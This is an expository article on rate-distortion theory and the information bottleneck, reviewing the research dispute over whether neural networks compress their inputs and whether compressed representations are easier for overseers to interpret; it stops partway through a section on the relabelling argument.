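# Rate-distortion theory and the trade-off between efficiency and interpretability in neural networks

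## What rate-distortion theory says and what it needs to be given

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. It gives the fewest bits needed to describe something when the description may contain a limited amount of error. Shannon (1959) developed the theory in detail in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, and engineers have since used it to judge how close a code for sound, images or video comes to the best possible one.

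Neural networks raise their own compression problem. A network has a limited number of neurons and parameters, and training tends to pack a lot of useful structure into them. Its builders want it small and cheap to run, while the people who have to check what it is doing want internal workings they can read. Must compressing a network for efficiency make it harder to understand, and if so, by how much?

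"By how much" is ambiguous. It could refer to the number of bits needed to store or send something, the effort a person needs to read an explanation, or the predictive performance a network may lose if its builders force it to be readable. These quantities are easy to confuse, but measuring one does not measure the others.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a random quantity is the average number of bits needed to identify its value. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of each pᵢ times log₂(1/pᵢ). A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A letter drawn from four with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits, which is also the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify the letter if you ask about the four in order from most to least likely.

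Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits you learn about X from knowing Y. It equals the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains once you know Y. If a messenger reports a fair coin flip and gets it wrong at random 11% of the time, the report carries about half a bit about the flip.

By the data-processing inequality, if someone computes Z from Y alone, then I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). Similarly, a photocopy of a photocopy can lose more of the original's detail, but it can't recover what the first copy lost.

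MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves that mutual information also stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling. If each word in a book is replaced with its own number from a fixed table, all the information is still there, but a reader without the table gets almost nothing from it. So mutual information does not measure whether anyone can read the result.

### The rate-distortion function

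Now allow some error. A distortion measure d(x, y) sets the cost of ending up with y when the truth was x. For a coin flip it might be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for a number it is usually the squared difference. An encoder takes a block of n symbols and turns it into one of 2^(nR) index numbers, which costs R bits per symbol. A decoder turns the index back into an approximate block. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate at which the average distortion can stay within D. Shannon's theorem equates it with an expression that contains no codes at all:

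R(D) is the minimum of I(X;Y) over all random ways of producing Y from X that keep the average of d(X, Y) at or below D.

Of all the ways of blurring X that stay within the permitted error, the solution is the one whose output retains the least information about X.

Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, give short proofs that the curve never rises as D grows and that it is convex. It never rises because a looser limit admits every blurring that a tighter limit does, and a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. It is convex because two blurrings can be mixed, using one for part of the time and the other for the rest. The mixture's distortion is the weighted average of the two distortions, while its mutual information is at most the weighted average of the two rates. In practice, convexity means diminishing returns, with the first bits reducing error the most.

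No code with distortion D can use fewer bits per symbol than R(D), and in general codes approach this limit only by encoding long blocks of symbols together. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* gives the example of fair coin flips. If 11% of the reconstructed flips may be wrong, the minimum is half a bit per flip, or about 50 bits per 100 flips. Storing 50 of the flips and guessing the other 50 also uses 50 bits, but gets 25% of the flips wrong on average.

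The limit also applies to average distortion. Cover and Thomas note that their theory does not directly cover the case where distortion means the largest error in a block. This matters for oversight because a description of a network that is excellent on nearly every input but badly wrong on one in a million can keep average distortion well within the limit, and that one input may be what the overseer (whoever has to judge the network's behaviour from what they can read) is looking for.

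### A worked case

The standard example is a number drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with variance 1, with squared error as the distortion. For D between 0 and 1,

R(D) = ½ log₂(1/D).

An average squared error of 1/4 requires 1 bit, and an error of 1/16 requires 2 bits. Each additional bit divides the error by four. If the permitted error is 1 or more, the rate is zero, because the decoder can output the mean every time.

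The floor comes from how much a description must reduce the reader's uncertainty. Before the description arrives, the reader's uncertainty is that of a Gaussian with variance 1. Afterwards, the reader is uncertain only about the remaining error, whose average square is at most D. This uncertainty is no greater than that of a Gaussian with variance D, because a Gaussian has the greatest uncertainty for a given average square. Any description that keeps within the limit must therefore convey at least the difference between the two Gaussian uncertainties, which is ½ log₂(1/D) bits.

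A code that rounds each number separately does worse. With 1 bit per number, the best such code records only the sign, and the decoder outputs +0.80 or −0.80. Cover and Thomas give the resulting error as 0.36, while the minimum possible is 0.25. Coding many numbers together as a block lowers the error toward that minimum, even when the numbers are independent, because separate rounding divides the space of possible blocks into rectangular boxes, which are an inefficient way to fill it.

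When a source has several independent Gaussian components with different variances, the best code under squared error sets a common error level and assigns bits only to the components whose variance exceeds it. This method is called reverse water-filling. For example, if the variances are 4, 1 and 1/16 and the error level is 1/4, the components get 2 bits, 1 bit and 0 bits. The code omits the smallest component, however much it may matter for some later purpose, because squared error depends only on the size of the error.

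The MIT notes prove that, under squared error, no source needs more bits than a Gaussian with the same variance. A source with more structure may need far fewer.

### Source, distortion and reader

Rate-distortion theory gives a number only after someone has chosen a source and a distortion measure. Shannon was explicit that R(D) depends on both, and small changes in either can change it a lot. If 11% of flips may be decoded wrongly, encoding a fair coin takes half a bit per flip. Encoding a coin that lands heads one time in ten takes no bits under the same limit, because a decoder that always answers "tails" is wrong only 10% of the time.

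The rate-distortion function depends as much on the distortion measure as on the source. Cover and Thomas give the example of a speech recording shifted very slightly in time, which has a large squared error against the original but sounds practically the same to a listener. The measure can also account for some of the worst-case errors that averaging leaves out. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys work in which a learning agent settles for a simplified model of its environment. One distortion measure it describes is the largest squared error in the value of any action in any situation. This is still averaged, but over the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in rather than over situations.

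The classical theory assumes that the reader is a decoder that already has the whole codebook, the table that turns each index back into a block, and that consulting it adds nothing to the rate. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Rate Distortion For Model Compression* that the codebook's length is left out because the sender transmits it once and then uses it for an endless stream of messages. At 1 bit per number and 100 numbers per block, the codebook has 2^100 entries. A machine may be able to compute entries as it needs them. But for a person trying to understand a network, learning what the symbols stand for may well be most of the work, and the rate doesn't include it.

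### Data, activations, weights and explanations

A neural network is a stack of layers. In a simple network, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights, applies a function such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. A layer's outputs for a particular input are its activations, and each position in the output list is a neuron.

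A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so a network may spread one feature over many neurons. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, such as French text and pictures of car wheels. Polysemantic neurons are common, and one proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap.

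A standard tool for pulling such mixtures apart is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of numbers that is usually much longer than x and consists mostly of zeros. Each entry in the list is a latent, and each latent has its own direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active latent by that latent's strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. In the basic design, training minimises

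‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the latents' strengths).

The squared error pulls the reconstruction towards the original, the penalty on strengths pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. (Some later designs drop the penalty and allow a fixed number of active latents.) The trade-off has the form of a rate-distortion problem, although the "rate" is usually the number of active latents rather than bits. Neither term measures whether a person can work out what a latent stands for. Researchers hope that sparse latents will be monosemantic, but they have to check afterwards.

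How these terms apply depends on what is being compressed. For data such as images, the source is the stream of images, the reader is a piece of software, and no neural network need be involved. For activations, the source is whatever text or images the researcher ran through the network, so different inputs can give a different curve. The distortion might be squared error in the activations, or how much worse the network predicts when the reconstruction replaces the original. These two measures can disagree badly. A direction with little variance contributes little to squared error, so reverse water-filling would discard it first, but the network's later layers may depend on it. By the data-processing inequality, those layers cannot recover the lost information from the reconstruction alone.

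When the theory is applied to weights, the source is awkward to choose. Gao and colleagues treat a model's weights as a random draw from some distribution, and measure distortion by how far the compressed model's outputs move from the original's, averaged over inputs. For a linear model with Gaussian weights and uncorrelated inputs, they derive a lower bound on the rate and prove that it is achievable. The best scheme is a weighted form of water-filling. It allows each weight an error inversely proportional to the average squared size of the input it multiplies, and gives no bits to weights that hardly affect the output. They concede that in practice people compress one particular model once, so there is no real distribution of weights. Their analysis still yields two rules of thumb, for pruning and rounding weights, which improved on the baseline in their tests on small image classifiers.

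In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem of the missing distribution by defining rate differently, as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a set of weights whose loss (error score on the training data) is within a chosen amount of the original model's. That length can't be computed exactly, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper bound. They applied this measure to grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. In networks with suitable regularisation (training pressure towards simpler solutions), the measured complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the network learned the general rule. This is suggestive for interpretability, since a network that has learned a rule presumably has less in it to explain. However, a short file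 can still be hard to understand, because file size measures only the length of the code.

Weight compression is also where the theory has been most directly useful. Engineers shrink large language models by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. *WaterSIC* (2026) presents a quantization method that is theoretically within 0.255 bit per weight of the information-theoretic limit. The gap comes from rounding to whole numbers, which produces the same inefficient boxes as in the Gaussian example. The same paper shows that GPTQ, an established quantization method, can in principle fall arbitrarily far short of the limit. In practice it seems to do much better. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, used input statistics from the language model Llama-3-8B and found that GPTQ, after a random rotation of the coordinates, comes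 within about 0.1 bit of WaterSIC when each weight gets a fairly generous number of bits. So for storage, the theory provides a limit and a way to measure how far a method is from it. A similar result would be useful for readability, but this one does not carry over by itself, because storing a weight in four bits instead of sixteen does not make it more meaningful to a human reader.

An explanation is the hardest of the four to fit into the theory. The source would be the behaviour being explained, and the distortion would be the gap between what the explanation predicts and what the network does. The rate would be the length of the explanation, which depends heavily on the reader. "Responds to French text" is a short description of a latent because the reader already knows what French is. Someone who didn't would need a far longer one.

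### A third quantity

A similar problem arose in image compression. Codes that minimise squared error at low bit rates tend to produce blurry pictures, which are close to the original on average but do not look like photographs. In *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, Blau and Michaeli (2019) added a third quantity, perceptual quality, to rate and distortion. They defined it as the distance between the probability distributions of decoded and real images, and looked for the lowest rate that keeps distortion within a limit D and this distance within a limit P.

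Low distortion and good perceptual quality are separate requirements. A decoder that ignored its input and produced a random realistic photograph would have perfect perceptual quality but very high distortion. An explanation of a network can similarly read well but have little to do with the network. Blau and Michaeli proved that, under mild conditions, requiring perfect perceptual quality raises the rate-distortion curve, so achieving it takes a higher rate or more distortion. In the simple binary case they solved exactly, the conflict is severe at low rates and slight at high ones. For squared error, they also proved that perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the error at the same rate.

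How much the requirement raises the error depends on its exact wording. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) collects the formulas proved since then. For a Gaussian source with variance 1 and a rate of 1 bit per number, the lowest squared error is 0.25. If each decoded number must individually follow the same distribution as the originals, the error rises only to about 0.27. If the whole sequence of decoded numbers must match the originals statistically, and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers, it rises to 0.5, the full factor of two. When the extra requirement is active, every component of a Gaussian source also gets some bits, including the low-variance ones that ordinary water-filling discards.

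The factor of two depends on squared error and on defining quality as a match between distributions, so there is no reason to expect it to hold for readability. Blau and Michaeli's method is the more useful precedent. They could quantify the trade-off with perceptual quality because they had a mathematical proxy for it, although they noted that researchers were still studying which distance best fits human perception. Readability has no agreed proxy, though researchers have recently tried polysemanticity as one.

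## The information bottleneck and the dispute over whether networks compress

Reverse water-filling discards the smallest components of a signal, even if a later task depends on them. The information bottleneck, introduced by Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek in 1999, avoids this by defining distortion in terms of the task. It compresses an input X, such as a photograph, into a description T that still carries information about a chosen target Y, such as the photograph's correct label. Tishby later proposed that neural networks learn to solve this problem as they train, and that this explains why they do well on new examples. If this were right, researchers could use rate-distortion theory to work out how much information about its input a good network should keep. Researchers have argued about the proposal since 2017, largely because they disagree about how to measure I(X;T),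 the information T carries about X, in a network.

### The bottleneck objective

The description T has to come from X alone, with no separate access to Y. Among all such descriptions, including random ones, the method looks for the one that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the rate. The second rewards information about the target, and one bit of that information offsets β bits of rate. When β is close to zero, the best T contains no information about X. As β grows, T retains more, until it contains all the information X carries about Y.

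Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, explain why this is a rate-distortion problem. An input x gives one forecast of Y, written p(y|x), and its description t gives another, p(y|t). The distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode Y with a code designed for the second forecast when the first is correct. Averaged over all inputs, it equals I(X;Y|T), the information about Y that X has and T has lost. Because T comes from X alone, this lost information is I(X;Y) − I(T;Y). The data fix I(X;Y), so minimising

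I(X;T) + β × (average distortion)

gives the same T as the original objective.

The distortion measure is fixed in ordinary rate-distortion theory, but in the information bottleneck it changes with the code, because p(y|t) depends on which inputs share the description t. The standard algorithm starts from a random assignment of inputs to descriptions. It computes p(y|t) for each t, reassigns each x to t with probability proportional to p(t) × exp(−β × distortion), and repeats. The problem is not convex, so the algorithm can converge to a suboptimal solution.

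Suppose a fair eight-sided die is rolled and Y records whether the result is above four. Storing the exact roll takes 3 bits. Storing only "high" or "low" takes 1 bit and gives the same information about Y, so it is the better description under the bottleneck objective. If Y instead recorded whether the roll was odd, the best description would be "odd" or "even", and also storing whether the roll was high or low would waste a bit.

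### The information plane

Every layer T of a simple network is a description of the input X. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed plotting each layer as a point on the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. By the data-processing inequality, neither coordinate can rise from one layer to the next. The best achievable descriptions form a curve, and a layer's distance from the curve would show how many bits it wastes.

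They also argued that compression helps a network generalize, meaning perform well on new examples. A network trains on a finite sample of n examples, so an estimate from that sample of how much information T carries about Y may be wrong. They cited a bound on this error of order K/√n for a fixed number of labels, where K is the effective number of distinct descriptions, roughly 2 to the power I(X;T). Each extra bit kept about the input doubles K, so the same bound requires four times as many examples.

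They concluded from this bound that compression is necessary for generalization, but the bound does not support that. It is a worst-case guarantee that a sufficiently compressed representation will generalize well, and an uncompressed one might also do so without the guarantee. They also saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the optimal point.

### The 2017 experiment

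Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on a task small enough to check every possible input. The inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, all equally likely. The digits stood for 12 points on a sphere, and the yes-or-no label followed a rule that rotating the sphere did not affect. Grouping the patterns that match under rotation gives 64 groups, so a good description of an input needs to record only its group.

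The networks had up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2. Each neuron used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. In the main experiment, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, each on 85% of the patterns. They used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples.

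To measure information, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and described a layer's state by its list of bin numbers. Because the input completely determines this state, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the state. It is 12 bits when all 4,096 patterns give different states, and it falls as more patterns share a state.

They saw two phases. For a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), I(T;Y) rose as the network fitted the labels. Then, over thousands of epochs, I(X;T) fell. The final layers lay very close to the theoretical curve. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby traced the change to the training noise. After about 350 epochs, the average adjustment to the weights had become small compared with the random differences between batches. They argued that the weights were now drifting at random among settings that fitted the training data, and that this drift erased unneeded detail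 about the input. They believed that the resulting compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. (Because very different networks ended up at the same point in the plane, they also thought that trying to interpret single neurons could be meaningless.)

Their own results complicated the link between compression and generalization. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the second phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed the overfitting largely to compression. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they checked only the change in training noise and did not measure I(X;T).

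### The activation-function objection

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019, first presented in 2018) repeated the experiment, replacing the tanh activation function with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They still found a fitting phase, but no compression phase.

Their explanation was that tanh neurons saturate. Suppose two inputs send totals of 0.2 and 0.5 into a tanh neuron. The outputs are 0.20 and 0.46, several bins apart. If training makes the weights ten times larger, the totals become 2 and 5 and the outputs become 0.96 and 0.9999, which both fall in the last of the 30 bins. Measured information drops, although the outputs still differ and a later layer could in principle tell them apart. A ReLU neuron would output 2 and 5 because its output has no upper limit.

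Saxe and colleagues also reproduced the original two phases with full-batch training, which uses all the examples at every step and so has no batch noise. This is strong evidence against random drift as the cause of the compression phase. In another test, where only part of the input was relevant to the task, the hidden layers compressed the irrelevant part during fitting, and total information about the input could keep rising throughout. They found no evident causal link between compression and generalization, since networks could have either without the other. The review *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that Saxe and colleagues object to a universal late phase of compression but accept that networks can compress.

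Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount the exchange. While the critical paper was under public review, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that the critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase. Later, Noshad and colleagues applied a new estimator to the disputed ReLU example and found one. In the doctoral dissertation *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv (2022) answers the critics by citing later studies that found compression with ReLU.

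In one of the more careful studies of this dispute, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev and colleagues (2019) fitted the bins to the activations each network produced. They found that compression does not require saturation, but that the amount of compression varies with the activation function and even between networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

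By 2020 the literature was evenly split. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) tabulated the experiments. Lorenzen and colleagues report that six studies in the table found a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the six negative studies, on infinitely wide networks, was by Shwartz-Ziv himself and Alexander Alemi.

### What binning measures

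A more basic objection is that I(X;T), the quantity everyone was trying to estimate, may not be able to fall. Lorenzen and colleagues cite a proof by Amjad and Geiger that it is infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs and any of the standard activation functions. Roughly, this is because an exact real number has infinitely many digits, and a layer that passes on a continuously varying quantity passes on all of them.

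With a finite set of N inputs, I(X;T) is finite but usually stays at its maximum, log₂ N. This is because random weights will almost certainly give every input its own exact activations if the activation function is invertible, as tanh is. In the 2017 experiment, I(X;T) would therefore be 12 bits in every hidden layer before, during and after the supposed compression. Any fall in the measured value comes from grouping activations into bins, and the number of bins limits how high that value can be. For a layer of two neurons with 30 bins each, the limit is 9.8 bits.

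*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes how Goldfeld and others had explained the binning results a year earlier. They added a little random noise to the output of each neuron. Noise blurs nearby activations together, so I(X;T) becomes finite and depends on the weights. Any compression in these noisy networks occurred because training had gathered inputs with the same label into tight clusters, where the noise made them hard to tell apart. Binning an ordinary network detects the same clustering, because clustered activations tend to share bins.

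On this account, the 2017 plots showed a real property of the activations' geometry but did not show the network losing information. Lorenzen and colleagues object that noisy networks differ from the deterministic ones people use, so the finding may not apply directly to them.

They instead trained networks that rounded their activations to a small set of values during training, so the information loss was real and later layers received only the rounded numbers. This let them compute I(X;T) exactly for the 12-bit task. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among hidden layers, only the last one in tanh networks did, and none did in ReLU networks. Wide layers could keep all the information even at low precision. They concluded that the original result was not an artefact of binning, and that the critics were also right that some networks have no compression phase.

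### Labels that follow from the input

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2019), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, found a problem with the theoretical curve that perfect measurement of I(X;T) would not fix. In most classification tasks, the input determines the label. Every bit in a description T can therefore be about the label, so the curve follows the straight line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) until T contains the whole label, then goes flat.

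In the die example, a description could report "high" or "low" on a random half of the rolls and leave the rest blank. It would use half a bit per roll and carry half a bit about Y, which puts it on the optimal curve, though it isn't an insightful summary of the roll. Changing the fraction of rolls reported gives every other point on the sloping part of the curve.

No value of β makes the objective single out a point partway along the sloping part. There, I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) equals (1 − β) × I(X;T), so the best choice is to keep nothing if β is below 1 and the whole label if β is above 1. When a network classifies accurately, all its layers contain nearly all the information about the label, so there is no trade-off between compression and prediction from one layer to the next.

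Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had anticipated part of this. They made their labelling rule probabilistic, so that each pattern had some probability of a "yes", and limited their analysis to rules of that kind. But the input still gave about 0.99 bits of information about a 1-bit label, so it nearly determined the label, and Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that the same problems appear approximately in that case.

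### ReLU networks that compress, and a revised theory

Gabrié and colleagues (2018) avoided binning by using formulas from statistical physics, which give the entropies of large networks whose weights have a suitable random structure. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that the work included a rigorous proof for two-layer networks and matched exact values in deep linear ones. Gabrié and colleagues also found compression in ReLU networks, which Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, describe as happening when the task has both relevant and irrelevant information. But the reviewer also understood the 2018 paper to show that compression was uncorrelated with generalization, and a supposed link between the two was why compression had attracted interest.

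Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replaced I(X;T) with a measure based on synergy, the information that inputs give only in combination. For example, if Y is whether two coin flips differ, neither flip alone tells you anything about Y, but the two together determine it. For each input feature, they add the information that the feature alone carries about a variable built from the network's outputs and the correct labels to the information that all the other features carry about it. They then average these sums over features. A lower value means that the network relies more on combinations. The new measure showed a compression phase for all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU, while the original measure showed one only for tanh.

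This does not show that the 2017 claim was right. Westphal and colleagues still used binning for their main results, although they report reproducing them with another estimator. More importantly, the new measure does not refer to hidden layers, so a fall in it can't show that they compress. Their main theorem assumes that the network predicts every training label correctly. In that case its outputs equal the labels and the measure depends only on the data, so two networks that fit the same data would get the same score even if their internal workings were completely different.

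### Binary networks and the limits of counting

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) studied networks for which I(X;T) is finite and can be estimated without binning. Each neuron in the layers they measured outputs only 0 or 1, so a layer of ten neurons has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible output patterns. They estimated a layer's entropy by counting how often each pattern occurred.

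Estimating entropy by counting patterns fails when there are far more possible patterns than samples. Nearly every sample then shows a new pattern, so the estimate is close to log₂ N for N samples, even if the true entropy is much higher. Nothnagel and Geiger demonstrated this with 1,000 samples of independent random bits, whose true entropy they knew. The estimates began to fall short at seven or eight bits per sample and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10.

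For k possible patterns, the theory they use calls for a sample of at least the order of k²/(log k)². With logarithms to base 2, ten neurons require about 1,024²/10², or roughly 10,500 samples. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so about ten binary neurons is the limit. Eleven would need about 35,000. (The formula gives only an order of magnitude, so the exact cut-off shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

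Many earlier studies look unreliable by this standard. One used at most 60,000 samples to measure layers of 20 binary neurons, which have about a million possible patterns. Nothnagel and Geiger make the same criticism of Lorenzen and colleagues, whose 8-bit activations give a layer of eight neurons about 10¹⁹ possible states. The criticism seems fair for their image experiments, but it is weaker for the 12-bit task, where the 4,096 patterns are the whole population and there is no sampling error.

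Nothnagel and Geiger stayed mostly within these limits and trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 set-ups. They used the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They also varied the weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. They measured compression as the drop in I(X;T) from its highest value to its average over the last 50 of 3,000 epochs, divided by that highest value.

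Compression was common, with I(X;T) falling by at least 25% in a large majority of the weight-decay experiments. In one network trained on MNIST, I(X;T) ended slightly above log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which suggests that the last hidden layer had mostly settled into ten patterns, one for each digit.

The measure counts any fall in I(X;T) from its peak, however early the peak comes. In the plotted training runs, I(X;T) was highest in the first epoch, because random weights produce random binary patterns. A large fall is therefore not enough to show a separate second phase. On CIFAR-10, one network lost information about the input before it had gained much about the label, which reverses the order reported in 2017.

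The results on generalization were inconsistent. For each type of network and each layer measured, Nothnagel and Geiger calculated the rank correlation between final I(X;T) and accuracy on held-out data. A negative value means that more compressed networks did better. The correlations ranged from −0.76, for one architecture on MNIST, to +0.86, for another on FashionMNIST. Of the 19 correlations, 4 were significantly negative and 12 were significantly positive, though two of the positive ones came from layers too wide for reliable estimates. In these experiments, compression was associated with lower accuracy more often than with higher accuracy.

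A layer can compress its input by discarding either irrelevant detail or information the task needs. In one small CIFAR-10 network, stronger weight decay reduced I(X;T), while accuracy first rose and then fell. The sign of the correlation between compression and accuracy therefore depends on the range of weight decay tested. Weight decay also affects accuracy in other ways, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of compression.

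### Language models

The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the same ideas to large language models during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They argue that pretraining is a form of lossy compression and that models approach the bottleneck limit.

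In their notation Z stands for the model's activations, X for the preceding text and Y for the text that follows. Ordinary binning would need far too much memory at this scale, so they used a soft-entropy estimator:

1. Rescale every activation vector to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size.
2. Choose 100 random reference directions in the same space.
3. Divide each vector among the 100 references, giving larger shares to those closest in direction.
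4. Average these shares over all vectors and take the entropy of the result.
5. Divide by log 100, so that the maximum is 1, and average over layers.

They estimate I(X;Z) by comparing this entropy with the entropy among vectors that have the same X. Long passages of text almost never repeat, so there would be almost no such vectors to compare. They therefore cut X down to the last one to four tokens (words or pieces of words), and Y to the same number of following tokens. They call this back-off, after an older technique in language modelling. Most of the estimates came from 10,000 samples of C4, a large collection of web text.

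Their summary score is I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), the information Z carries about what follows (Y) divided by the information it carries about what came before (X). They treat a score of 1 as optimal compression.

The trajectory of OLMo2 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model with published training checkpoints, resembled the one from 2017. I(Y;Z) rose first. Then, as the model's predictions improved more slowly, I(X;Z) fell and the ratio moved towards 1. With three or four tokens of context, both quantities fell in the later phase. The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase, then oscillated and moved slowly away from the limit.

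Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. Their other results suggest that the amount of training also matters. A 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model also did not approach the limit. But in the Pythia family, which trained on much less text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding near the end of training.

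Across 47 open models, the ratio for single tokens had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. It did not predict performance on the benchmark that tests following precise instructions. Because these finished models differ in many ways, the correlation doesn't show that compression caused the better performance.

#### How much depends on the estimator

When Conklin and colleagues halved the number of reference directions, the values changed but the two-phase pattern remained. The pattern also appeared on two other datasets and with a different way of averaging over tokens, so it is not an accident of one setting. But all these tests use the same soft-entropy method, and in the earlier dispute the results changed when researchers switched methods.

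Like binning, the method seems to measure clustering. It describes activations by their closeness to 100 directions, in a space that has 5,120 dimensions for the largest OLMo2 model. It therefore gives similar descriptions to activations that point in similar directions, even if later layers can easily distinguish them. Back-off does keep the true I(X;Z) finite, since a token has finite entropy. But if the current token can be recovered exactly from the activations throughout training, the true value never changes, and a fall in the estimate reflects only a change in how the activations are arranged. The paper claims only that its estimate is useful for comparing models on the same data, not that it gives the true entropy.

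#### How much depends on the simplified limit

The limit in their plots is the line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z), which they acknowledge is generally looser than the true bottleneck curve. They could compute the curve only for vocabularies of up to about 50,000 tokens, and otherwise assumed that it follows the line until Z holds all the information X has about Y. For the largest vocabulary they could handle, that point is at around 0.7 on their scale, and no model's single-token I(X;Z) was above 0.15.

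The line is the right curve when X determines Y, but text does not determine what comes next. In the earlier example, X is a fair coin flip and Y is a report of it that is wrong 11% of the time, so they share half a bit. The smallest representation that keeps all of that half bit is X itself, which takes 1 bit, so its ratio is only 0.5. Less exact descriptions of X have slightly higher ratios, but none can exceed about 0.61. An optimal representation can therefore have a ratio well below 1. The ratio also tends to be higher for representations that keep less, even among those on the true curve, so comparing two models by this ratio partly compares how much they keep.

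Back-off weakens the limit further. The data-processing inequality guarantees that I(Y;Z) is at most I(X;Z) only if Z depends on X alone. When X is a single token, Z still depends on all the earlier ones. Suppose the next token depended only on the token before last. A model could retain that token and discard the current one, so its activations would carry a great deal of information about Y and none about X. The line is therefore not a strict limit for the shortened texts in the plots. Some of the four-token estimates do cross it, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to noise from sparse data.

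Their finding of a two-phase trajectory does not depend on where the limit lies, so it is more robust than the claim that language models are close to optimal compression, which remains unproved.

### What is established about compression

Measured information about the input often falls during training, including in binary networks, where measuring it involves no binning. But this fall doesn't occur in every network, and it can occur without the batch noise proposed as its cause. More compressed networks also do not reliably generalize better. Nobody has a dependable estimate of the true I(X;T) for the larger networks in practical use, so a network's position in the information plane can't yet be used to measure how efficiently it represents its input.

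Spiridonov and colleagues measure something more limited, which is how much of a layer's own input a specified decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. They applied a linear decoder to nine image-recognition networks. In seven of them, among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, the decoder could recover nearly all of the input's variance in the first layer but only 10% to 40% in the last. Much of this loss seems to come from the architecture, because layers that squeeze varied input into fewer outputs lose more. Compared with random weights, training increased the loss in some networks and reduced it in others. These figures would change with a different decoder, but unlike I(X;T) they can be calculated for large networks.

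## Whether a shorter code is easier to read

If a network compresses its input to the bottleneck limit, it keeps only what its task needs, and an overseer might hope that what remains is easier to read. Johannes Kepler's three laws of planetary motion give some reason for this hope. They condense two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations, and someone who learns them understands the planets better than someone who has only the tables.

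*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares Kepler with a stenographer who copies the same tables in shorthand. The shorthand is also much shorter than the tables, but it doesn't teach anyone astronomy.

### The relabelling argument

The main objection to measuring readability with mutual information has two premises.

1. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible relabelling, as the MIT notes prove. For a code T and a relabelling f, I(f(T);Y) = I(T;Y) for every Y, because neither relabelling nor undoing it can add information about Y.
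2. An invertible relabelling can turn a readable code into an unreadable one. Encryption does exactly this.

A measure that depends only on the mutual information between the whole code and other quantities can't capture readability, because it has to give a message and its encrypted version the same score. A measure of readability should score the original message higher.

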